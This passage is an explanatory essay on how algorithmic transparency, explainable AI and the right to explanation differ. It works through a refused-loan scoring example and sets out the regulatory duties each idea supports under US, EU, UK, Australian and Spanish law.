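# Algorithmic Transparency, Explainable AI and the Right to Explanation: How They Differ, Where They Overlap and What Duties Each Supports

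## What the three terms mean

Algorithmic transparency, explainable AI and the right to explanation all concern what people should be able to learn when a computer system helps to judge them. Lenders, employers and public offices use such systems to score loan applicants, rank job candidates and select tax returns for inspection. The people being judged often cannot find out how the result came about.

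*Algorithmic transparency* is openness about the existence, purpose, data, workings and performance of an automated system. The public, users, regulators and researchers can all have a claim to it. *Explainability* is how well people can understand the way a system's model turns inputs into outputs. *Explainable AI* (XAI) is the research field that tries to improve explainability, and the term also covers the field's methods. The *right to explanation* is a person's enforceable claim to an account of a decision that affects them.

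Policy documents often use the three terms interchangeably, which matters when someone has to comply. A legislature that wants applicants to learn why they were refused may instead write a duty to publish documentation. An engineer told to "make the system explainable" may build a tool that only other engineers can understand.

### One refused loan

Take a bank that decides on small loans with a formula. For each applicant it computes a score:

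z = −1.0 + 0.05 × income (thousands of euros) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at address

The bank approves the loan if z is at least 0. One applicant has an income of 28, two missed payments and one year at the address. The income adds 1.4, the missed payments subtract 1.6 and the year at the address adds 0.2. These sum to zero, so z stays at its starting value of −1.0 and the bank refuses the loan.

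Algorithmic transparency would mean publishing an entry about this system on the bank's website or in an official register. The entry might state that the bank scores loan applications automatically, that the score draws on income, payment history and time at address, how often the score is wrong, and which department is responsible for it. Anyone could read the entry, and the refusal would not change it. A very open bank would publish the formula too, but the entry would still contain nothing about the applicant.

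In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, the law professor Christopher Yoo (2024) observes that calls for transparency often focus on a system's variables and their weights, and argues that any meaningful transparency regime must also include key information about the training data. In the loan model, the bank presumably got its figure of 0.8 per missed payment from earlier loans. If those loans all came from one region in one bad year, the published formula would not show this.

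Explainability concerns how the three inputs produce −1.0. Here the explanation is the short sum above, which a person can check by hand. A model simple enough for people to understand directly, like this one, is called an *interpretable model*. For a larger model, the bank would need a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Even with this small formula, dividing the result among the inputs or finding a change that would have reversed it takes further calculation. Explainability does not determine who sees the explanation. The bank's credit analysts may fully understand the −1.0 while the applicant learns only that the application was unsuccessful.

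Under the right to explanation, the applicant would get a letter instead of that line. The letter might state that an automated score led to the refusal and that the two missed payments were the only item on file that lowered the score, and it might explain how to object. Only this applicant can demand the letter, and if the bank ignores the demand, the applicant can go to a regulator or a court. The letter need not contain the formula or show that 0.8 per missed payment is a fair or lawful penalty. Showing that would be a *justification*, which gives reasons why the decision was right rather than an account of how it was made.

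### Where the terms come from

The oldest of the three ideas has its roots in American consumer credit. Brill (2015), then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recounted the history in a speech at New York University, *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*. Credit bureaus collected more and more personal data during the 1950s and 1960s, and the public became increasingly uneasy. Congress responded in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave consumers rights to see, dispute and correct their credit reports and required firms to notify anyone they turned down on the basis of a report. Lenders later reduced the reports to a single score, and car insurers began to use it to set premiums. In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to investigate, and after a study of nearly four years the agency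 reported that the scores did not act as a stand-in for race or sex in that setting.

The 1970 Act gave each consumer access to their own file, which is closer to an individual right than to transparency in the sense used here. The insurance study provided transparency in that sense by giving everyone general knowledge about a scoring practice. Brill valued this kind of transparency but thought that it "doesn't scale", since no agency could study every score in use. Brill also held that an algorithm's input data and results can matter more to consumers than the algorithm itself.

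The phrase "algorithmic transparency" was in use by April 2015, when Computerworld reported that a new FTC research office would work on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, began an international campaign under the same slogan that year, according to EPIC (2017). Reference works sometimes credit the phrase to Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who published a study of algorithms in journalism under that title in 2016. Their contribution was an inventory of what a news organisation could usefully disclose, based on case studies they put to 50 people from newsrooms and universities. In Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos grouped the answers into four layers: the data, the model, the inferences (including their errors and uncertainty) and the interface through which readers meet the disclosure. For the bank, these would be its records of past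 loans, the formula, the score with its error rate, and the web page or leaflet where customers would find this information. Diakopoulos added that an account of the software alone is incomplete, because people are involved in such systems at every stage.

The term "explainable AI" became common through a military research programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, formulated the programme in 2015, started it in 2017 and closed it in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The problem it addressed dates back to early AI systems, which reasoned with explicit logical rules and could print a trace of their steps. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), these traces didn't give users enough to follow the reasoning. Machine learning models later performed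 better, but their internal workings were opaque. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their rationale to users, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future.

DARPA deliberately chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent", partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. It assigned one of its twelve research teams to work out what makes an explanation satisfy people. DARPA judged success by whether users were satisfied, formed an accurate picture of the system, did their task better and trusted the system to the right extent. Gunning and Aha's examples of users are an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data system and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. In the loan case, the equivalent user is the bank's credit officer. The refused applicant does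 not rely on the score or have a task to perform with it, so a method that does well by DARPA's measures may still be of little use to that person.

The term "right to explanation" entered general debate in 2016, within months of the European Parliament's adoption of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the new law would "effectively create" such a right. Lawyers have disputed this reading ever since. Goodman and Flaxman relied on provisions that entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They proposed that an adequate explanation should, at a minimum, describe how input features relate to predictions, such as whether the model is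 more or less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

That question calls for a *global explanation*, an account of how the model works in general, such as "Every missed payment lowers a score by 0.8." The applicant with the letter wants a *local explanation*, an account of one particular output, such as "Your two missed payments lowered your score by 1.6." So from its first use, the phrase "right to explanation" combined a legal claim belonging to one person with a technical standard that partly concerned everyone, which led to much of the later confusion.

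### Three sources of opacity

Goodman and Flaxman borrowed a typology from the sociologist Jenna Burrell that helps show what each idea is useful for. Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. A company or public authority may deliberately conceal it. Most people may lack the technical training to understand the code, even with full access. Or the model may calculate over so many dimensions at once that human reasoning cannot follow it, and training helps only to a limited extent.

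Algorithmic transparency is best suited to addressing secrecy. If a bank hides the fact that it scores applicants, a duty to publish would make it disclose this publicly. A right to explanation also reduces secrecy, but only for the person who invokes it and only about one decision.

None of the three closes the gap in technical literacy on its own. A right to explanation helps when the law requires plain language, and Goodman and Flaxman point to the GDPR's requirement that communications be in "concise, intelligible and easily accessible form". Publishers can also write for several audiences at once. Diakopoulos's example is a BuzzFeed News investigation from January 2016, which used betting odds to identify tennis players who might have lost matches on purpose. BuzzFeed published a short illustrated article for casual readers, with a detailed account of the method and the annotated source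 code for those who wanted more. It withheld the names of the 15 players because its statistics did not prove match-fixing, but a group of Stanford undergraduates used the published material to collect the data again and soon identified all of them.

Explainability addresses the problem of complexity, which transparency and the right to explanation do not. The loan formula is simple, but the bank might replace it with a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, or a neural network with many layers of learned weights. Goodman and Flaxman call random forests a particular challenge, because their predictions come from averaging, and neural networks perhaps the biggest challenge. Even if the bank publishes every weight, readers, including experts, may still be unable to tell why an applicant with two missed payments got their score. A court can order the bank to send the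 applicant a letter, but the letter can describe what the model did only if someone at the bank is able to find out.

Removing one barrier therefore tends to reveal the next. A bank that stops keeping its formulas secret finds that customers cannot read them. If it then hires good writers to explain them, and the model is complicated enough, it may find that nobody understands the model well enough to tell the writers how it works.

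### How official texts draw the lines

Governments and standards bodies still have not settled this vocabulary. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, surveyed the field in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025). It found that there is no clear consensus on what transparency, explainability and interpretability mean, and that some writers use the words interchangeably.

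The EU's AI Act puts explainability inside transparency. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out the law's purposes without themselves imposing duties, transparency means developing and using AI systems "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability". Under the same definition, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should know what it can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights. (A *deployer*, in EU law, is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, here the bank. A *provider* is whoever develops the system and supplies it under their own name, perhaps a software company that sold the bank its formula.)

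The wording comes from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. PANELFIT, a European research project on law and ethics in information technology, summarises the guidelines as dividing transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Under this definition, explainability covers both a system's technical processes and the human decisions around it. It would include the bank's decision to use a formula for small loans, which no XAI method applied to the formula could reveal.

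The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, covers both terms in Principle 1.3 of its AI recommendation, headed "Transparency and explainability" in the version adopted in May 2024 (OECD, 2024). The principle asks organisations and people active in AI to provide meaningful information that fosters a general understanding of AI systems and makes people aware when they are dealing with one. Where "feasible and useful", they should also give plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that the people it affects can understand it. The last item, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft paraphrases it, is to enable those whom an output harms to challenge it. The list includes elements of all three ideas, but it does not create a legal right to explanation. The recommendation is not binding, so an applicant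 cannot sue the bank under it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the terms most sharply, in a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that it is now revising. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency answers "what happened" in a system, explainability answers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers "why", along with what the output means to the user. In the loan example, what happened is that the system took in three facts about the applicant and returned −1.0, and the bank refused the loan. How it happened is the weighted sum. Why it happened also depends on the bank's cutoff, which is not part of the sum. The bank treats any score below zero as too great a risk, and this applicant's score fell a full point short. Somebody who doesn't know the cutoff can't tell what −1.0 means.

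NIST has not always distinguished the terms this way. In a draft taxonomy two years earlier, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient for judging compliance, and interpretability to whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision. CERRE proposes another division for applying the AI Act, in which transparency concerns understanding how a system works in general, and interpretability in the narrow sense means understanding why it produced a certain output.

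Computer scientists often call a model "transparent" if people can understand it as it stands, whether or not anyone has disclosed it. In this sense, the bank's formula would be transparent even if the bank kept it secret. CERRE warns against confusing such "transparent models" with algorithmic transparency.

A reader has to check who receives what information under each "transparency" duty. Recital 72 of the EU AI Act, for example, calls for transparency so that deployers can understand how a high-risk system works. A software company could fully meet that aim by sending the bank a good manual, and the applicant would learn nothing.

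### The three ideas compared

The table shows the usual case for each idea, but some laws depart from it. *Controller* is the EU data protection term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which for the loan is again the bank.

| | Algorithmic transparency | Explainability | Right to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The system and its use | The way a model gets from inputs to outputs, in general or in one case | One decision about one person |
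| Addressee | The public, users, regulators, researchers | Whoever needs to understand the model, most often developers, deployers' staff and auditors | The affected person |
| Timing | Before use and for as long as use continues | At the design stage for an interpretable model, after the output for a post-hoc explanation | Usually after the decision, with the notice or on request |
| Duty-holder | Provider or deployer, including public bodies | Mainly the provider, who chooses the model, where a law or contract creates a duty at all | The controller or deployer responsible for the decision |
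| Typical failure | Documents that nobody reads or can understand | An account that is clear but untrue to the model, or true but clear only to specialists | A stock letter with no usable reason in it |
| In the loan case | The public entry | The sum that gives −1.0 | The letter |

The duty-holder row does not show that explainability is a property, which a model has to a greater or lesser degree, and so does not itself oblige anyone to do anything. Publishing information and sending a letter of reasons are acts, so a law can order them directly. To get explainability, a law has to require some other act, such as choosing a simpler model or supplying information that lets a deployer interpret the output.

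### Each without the others

Since the three ideas differ in so many respects, any one of them can be present while the others are missing.

The most familiar case is a model that is published but not understood. CERRE gives the example of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The values of its billions of parameters specify the model completely, and a developer can put all of them online for anyone to download. Yet CERRE notes that knowing these values does little to help people understand the model or its outputs. A bank that scored applicants with such a model could publish every parameter and still leave its customers, and very probably its own staff, unable to explain any refusal.

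The loan formula in the safe is the reverse case. It consists of four numbers and a threshold, so a school pupil could apply it. The bank's employees can explain every score they have issued, but nobody outside the bank knows the formula exists. Firms have motives for secrecy that do not depend on complexity. Diakopoulos found that people in the news industry worried about proprietary methods, about outsiders gaming a system once they knew its rules, and about the cost of preparing disclosures. Simplicity may increase the worry about gaming, because applicants can more easily exploit a rule they understand.

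Organisations can give reasons for a decision without using XAI. A branch manager who turned down a loan in 1960 could write to the customer that two missed payments had decided the matter. A lender can still give reasons without XAI when a model is involved. On CERRE's reading, the AI Act's right to explanation covers the system's role in the decision-making procedure, but not an explanation of its output. A credit officer could meet such a demand by writing that the bank obtained an automated score, that it refuses every application with a score below zero, and that no member of staff looked at the file before the refusal went out. This explanation would be true and of some use to an applicant who wanted to object, but the officer could write it without knowing how the model arrived at the score of −1.0.

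## The case for openness to the public and to regulators

The letter to the refused loan applicant listed the two missed payments and had no reason to mention the address. A neighbour with the same income and the same two missed payments, but six years at their address, would have scored zero and got the loan. Under the bank's formula, each year without moving counts the same as €4,000 of extra income. Students, tenants and recent immigrants will tend to lose out as a result, and none of them could discover this from their own letter, however truthful it was, because finding the pattern would require comparing a few thousand applications.

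Advocates of algorithmic transparency base their case on harms of this kind. A rule that treats a group badly may be hard to detect in any single file, so the information has to reach people who can compare files, such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

### What one person cannot see

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes errors in Colorado's computer system for deciding welfare benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, and the state made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions as a result. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appeared in no state or federal law. Patients had little reason to suspect the software, since the refusals appeared to apply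 the law. Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new policy without the public notice and consultation that American agencies must provide before changing a rule. She wanted the source code of such systems released so that outsiders could find the errors.

Diakopoulos had collected private-sector examples before the newsroom study with Koliska. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that the office-supply chain Staples showed online shoppers different prices for the same stapler, depending on where it thought they were. Shoppers within about 20 miles of a rival's store usually saw the lower price, and the areas with lower prices had higher average incomes. Each shopper saw only one price, so they had no reason to complain.

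Four years later the news organisation ProPublica used a public-records request to obtain risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the software, replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were correct, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot in general meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. Finding the disparity required comparing scores and outcomes across many defendants, which no defendant could have done with only their own score.

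The reporters did not see the formula in either investigation. The Journal simulated visits from all over the country, and ProPublica worked from scores and outcomes. This fits Brill's emphasis on inputs and results over the algorithm itself. In Colorado, by contrast, the errors were in written rules, which a reader of the code could have checked against the statute. So what outsiders need to see depends on whether they are looking for a wrong rule or a bad pattern in the results. They may also need a legal right to see it, because nobody can test a lender by applying for thousands of loans the way they can test a shop by repeatedly loading its web page.

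Frank Pasquale, also a law professor, added a political argument in *The Black Box Society* (2015). Pasquale argued that banks, data brokers and search companies keep ever more detailed records on individuals, while trade secrecy shields the companies' own methods. Customers can't leave a company over a practice they don't know about, and legislators can't regulate it. Citron and Pasquale had already proposed, in *The Scored Society* (2014), that the FTC should get access to credit-scoring systems and test them for bias. They cited a study of 500,000 consumer files in which 29% of people had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three national credit bureaus, a gap that someone who knows only one of their scores can't detect.

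Pasquale argues for "qualified transparency" rather than publishing everything online. Lawmakers would decide separately how much a firm must reveal, to whom and how soon. Recent disclosure laws differ widely on these points.

### Notices that a system is in use

The shallowest kind of disclosure is telling people only that a machine is involved. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes several duties of this kind. Providers must design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers who use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must inform the people exposed to it. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, as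 well as AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

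None of this helps the loan applicant, because the bank's system does not chat, generate pictures or analyse faces. Article 26(11) of the AI Act separately requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but it will not apply to credit scoring before December 2027.

Australia's new duty is about decisions, whatever technology produces them. It comes from Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024), and from 10 December 2026 it obliges organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

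- A computer program makes the decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, reads "computer program" broadly enough to include a spreadsheet with automated formulas. A decision also remains in scope when a manager signs off every result, if the program's ranking or recommendation substantially influences the outcome.

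An Australian bank that used the loan formula would meet all three conditions. Its privacy policy would have to list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions it makes or helps to make, but not the weights. HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain that organisations do not generally need to disclose source code or the precise workings of an algorithm, and that the change gives customers no general right to a human review. A reader could learn that the bank uses address history, which the refused applicant's letter left out, but not that a year at an address offsets €4,000 of income. A tenants' association would know what to ask the bank but would lack the data to answer the question itself.

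The regulator had to work out where the duty ends. In May 2026, OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) asked for views on hypothetical borderline cases, including differential pricing and a discriminatory targeted job advertisement. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) announced the regulator's guidance in September, ten weeks before the duty's start date. HopgoodGanim Lawyers now list software that uses personal information to set different prices for "significant goods or services" among the cases the duty may cover.

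### Public registers

A journalist who wanted to know which Australian companies score their customers would have to read each company's privacy policy, whereas a register would put this information in one place.

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, run by the European Commission, and Article 49 determines who must register. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market for one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and hiring. The entry states the system's intended purpose, briefly describes the data it uses and its operating logic, lists the countries where it is available and includes the instructions for use. Public authorities must also register their own use of such systems and include a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

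Private deployers do not have to register their use of a system. If a software company sold the bank its scoring system, anyone could look the system up in the database, but the database would not show that the bank uses it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

The 2026 amendments reduced the information that some providers must enter in the database. A provider whose system belongs to a listed area may conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Because the provider makes this assessment itself, the Act still requires it to register. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish this registration. Parliament and the member states kept it but shortened the form by deleting points 7 and 9 from section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 had required a short summary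 of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 had required a list of the member states where the system was available. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains the cut in recital 22. It calls registration crucial for "effective market surveillance and public accountability" but aims to make it cheaper and more proportionate. Providers must still document their assessment, and national authorities can request it.

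The grounds are thus now available to the regulator rather than the public, which is a loss for the collective argument. A researcher who suspected that companies were routinely classing hiring tools as harmless could have compared hundreds of summaries to look for boilerplate. A regulator can still read the full assessments, but has to decide which ones to request.

National registers have mostly covered the public sector. The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. A department must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. Each record has a short summary in plain language, followed by a longer section for specialists that covers who is responsible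 for the tool, how it fits into the decision, its data and model, and its risks. The duty rests on government policy, and Parliament has set no penalty for failing to publish a record.

The Netherlands opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022. The year before, the government had fallen over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system. Registration was voluntary at first, while the government prepared to make it compulsory. Only the EU database is based on a statute enforced with fines, although the EU, British and Dutch registers look similar to a visitor.

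### How platforms rank, and who may check

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms, including social networks and marketplaces, that use a recommender system, the software that decides what users see and in what order. Only small firms are exempt. A platform must set out the system's "main parameters" in plain language in its terms and conditions. It must identify the most important criteria, give reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change them.

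Under a rule like this, the bank would have to write something like "We look chiefly at missed payments, then at income and time at address. Missed payments count most because they best predicted default among our past customers." This is a global explanation, although Article 27 is headed "Recommender system transparency". A platform can't write such a passage unless someone there knows how the system behaves in general, so the duty to publish it is also a duty to be able to explain the system. Transparency and explainability therefore overlap almost completely here.

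The explanation can be quite shallow, though. A video platform may truthfully list "how likely you are to watch to the end" among its main parameters. A large model estimates that likelihood, and Article 27 doesn't clearly oblige the platform to explain how. Users learn what the platform is aiming for, but very little about why a particular video appeared in their feed.

The terms and conditions also would not expose a collective harm, such as a feed that shows extreme diet videos mainly to teenagers with eating disorders. To address this, Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share information with regulators and researchers. They must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms to regulators on request, and give internal data to researchers vetted by a national regulator. The researchers must belong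 to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or to minors, and the measures platforms take against those risks. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to use this route since October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

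Article 40 also gives researchers a claim to data already public on a platform. Before that, access depended on the company's goodwill. In August 2024, for instance, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Reporters, on whom Diakopoulos's examples depended, gain less from Article 40 because they cannot become vetted researchers unless they are affiliated with a research organisation.

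### Disclosure at work

An employer's algorithm affects a limited group of people who know each other and can compare their experiences. Since 2021, Spanish law has entitled works councils, which represent a company's employees, to learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). A council can compare the shifts and bonuses of many colleagues, which a single employee cannot do. Employees without a representative body have nobody to make this comparison for them.

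Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, requires employers to give information directly to each worker, as part of a wider reform of what they must tell new staff. *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026) lists access to algorithmic criteria and rules alongside matters such as pay, hours and probation, and announces that employers will no longer have two months to supply the information. One reason for informing workers, according to an undated guide from the labour ministry, is that they may believe people are making decisions that in fact come from software.

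Spanish employers must tell each worker in writing that automated decision-making systems exist, according to *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on a legal briefing. If a system feeds into decisions on matters such as hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work or dismissal, employers must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules. New employees must receive this information before they start. Existing employees can request it, and the employer then has 30 working days to answer. Employers must tell staff about any change no later than the day it takes effect. For some other items in the contract, an employer may refer to the law or the collective agreement instead, but Rijo reports that employers cannot do this for algorithms.

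The decree departs from the usual pattern by giving general information to an individual. A warehouse worker might learn that the scheduling program gives Sunday shifts to people with low picking rates, and every colleague scheduled by it would get the same text. The worker would have to use another law to find out their own picking rate and why they were working a particular Sunday.

The EU's Platform Work Directive combines the two Spanish routes for people who get their work through an app, such as delivery riders and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers, their representatives and, on request, the authorities about its automated systems. The information includes the main parameters and their relative importance, much as in the DSA.

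### What developers of large models must publish

A company that develops a general-purpose model, such as the kind behind chatbots, cannot know everything its customers will do with it, but it can describe the model. Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires different descriptions for different readers. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators on how they trained and tested the model, give companies that build products on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content for the public. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks larger providers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by volume of content. This partly meets Yoo's demand that transparency include training data.

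California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a smaller group. It applies to "frontier developers", whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework on their websites describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Developers must report critical safety incidents to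 the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

A developer could meet every one of these duties without being able to explain anything its model does in a given case. Suppose a chatbot encourages one shopkeeper to apply for a loan and discourages another with nearly identical accounts. The developer may have published an accurate framework, risk summary and list of scraped domains, and its engineers may still not know why the two answers differed. Anthropic had been publishing its safety framework for more than a year and a half when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers do not know in any precise way why a model that summarises a document chooses certain words over others.

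This does not weaken the case for SB 53, because an official can judge whether a company tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and how it responded to the results, without knowing how the model generates its text. But the documents are not a substitute for an explanation, and legislators would need a different law to give the shopkeepers one.

### Seeing without controlling

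In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, questioned the assumption behind all such duties. They argue that people who call for transparency tend to suppose that whoever sees inside a system will understand it and can then hold someone to account. They list ten ways this goes wrong. Readers may not understand what they see. A company can hide the one important fact among thousands of pages. Disclosure can hurt people, as it did the tennis players in the BuzzFeed investigation. Systems change, so accurate descriptions may soon be outdated. The ideal of transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. And if those who disclose a wrong face no consequences, the public may only become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions around the code,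 than inside it.

Most of this applies to the bank. If it published its formula, few customers would work out the trade-off between moving house and €4,000 of income. A newspaper might work it out for them, but the bank could reply that the formula is legal and keep using it.

Defenders of disclosure can accept nearly all of these points as criticisms of one document addressed to everybody. Pasquale's questions about depth, audience and timing already imply something else, as does Diakopoulos's advice to write for casual and expert readers separately. On this view, disclosure should come in layers, with each audience getting what it can use. Taken together, the current laws come fairly close to this:

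| Audience | What it receives | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Notices that AI is in use, privacy policies, register entries, training-data summaries, safety frameworks | Providers, some deployers, public bodies, frontier developers |
| Platform users | Main parameters of the recommender system | Online platforms |
| Workers and their representatives | Criteria and rules of systems that affect their working conditions | Employers, digital labour platforms |
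| Companies that build on a model | Its capabilities and limitations | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Vetted researchers | Internal data on systemic risks | The largest platforms and search engines |
| Regulators | Technical documentation, explanations of algorithms, incident reports | Providers, platforms, frontier developers |

Layering deals well with the problem of understanding, because a regulator or a university can employ statisticians and a customer usually can't. It also reduces the harm from disclosure, since sensitive data goes to a few people who must protect it. Duties to report changes, like those in Spain and California, help keep descriptions up to date.

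The objection about power is harder to answer, because a better-informed audience may be just as helpless. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act matter more than any register here, because they let officials act on the problems they find. They put the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, in charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within the very largest platforms, with some exceptions. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the office can order companies to explain these systems and give it access to them. It can also enter business premises, question staff and copy records. It can order a company to correct a breach, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company does not comply. National equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation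 they need, in accessible language, through the market regulators.

Confidential disclosure requires the public to trust the official who receives it. In Colorado the state itself was running the faulty program, so confidential disclosure to the government would have shown the 900 wrong rules to the people who had already missed them. This is a good reason to keep some disclosure public even where few people will read it, and it makes the loss of the short summaries from the EU database harder to defend.

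Layering does least for the person whose case raised the question. A regulator that examined the bank's records might find that the formula disadvantaged frequent movers and make the bank change it for future customers. It could do this from aggregate figures alone, without opening the file of the applicant with two missed payments and one year at the address.

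## The case for a personal right to explanation

Even if the lender corrects the formula for future customers, the applicant with two missed payments still has no loan. That applicant may also have a complaint that no aggregate figure would reveal, such as that one of the missed payments belongs to a stranger with the same name. Supporters of a right to explanation argue that someone who has to live with a decision should be able to find out why it went against them, however well the system performs on average.

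### Why people need reasons

Citron's *Technological Due Process*, the article about Colorado's benefits software, treated this as an old legal problem in a new form. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before stopping their payments. Recipients need the notice because they can't bring evidence against a reason they don't know. Citron argued that automation undermined both safeguards. Many programs kept no record of the facts and rules behind a result, so agencies could not put proper reasons in the notice. The official at the hearing had little to examine except the computer's answer, which people tend to trust too much. Citron wanted agencies to log the facts and rules behind every decision, and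 hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer.

Teachers in Houston took a claim of this kind to a federal court. To decide whom to dismiss, their school district used scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results, and the company kept its software secret. In May 2017 the judge let the due-process claim go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The teachers already knew that a bad score meant their pupils had progressed less than the model predicted. They wanted enough information to find a mistake in the score, which a one-sentence explanation would not have given them.

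The constitutional guarantee binds governments, so it would not help the loan applicant against a private bank. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a broader moral argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to look after one's own interests in dealing with institutions with power over one's life. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied them, so they can correct an error or hold someone responsible. An applicant who knew that the bank counts years at an address could apply before moving house. One who learns this too late can still check whether the missed payments are real. Vredenburgh thinks institutions also owe people an account of what their rules are for, which is already a justification.

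To correct an error, an applicant needs a true account of one past decision. Planning for the next application also requires that account to still hold, and a bank that retrains its model every few months can't promise that.

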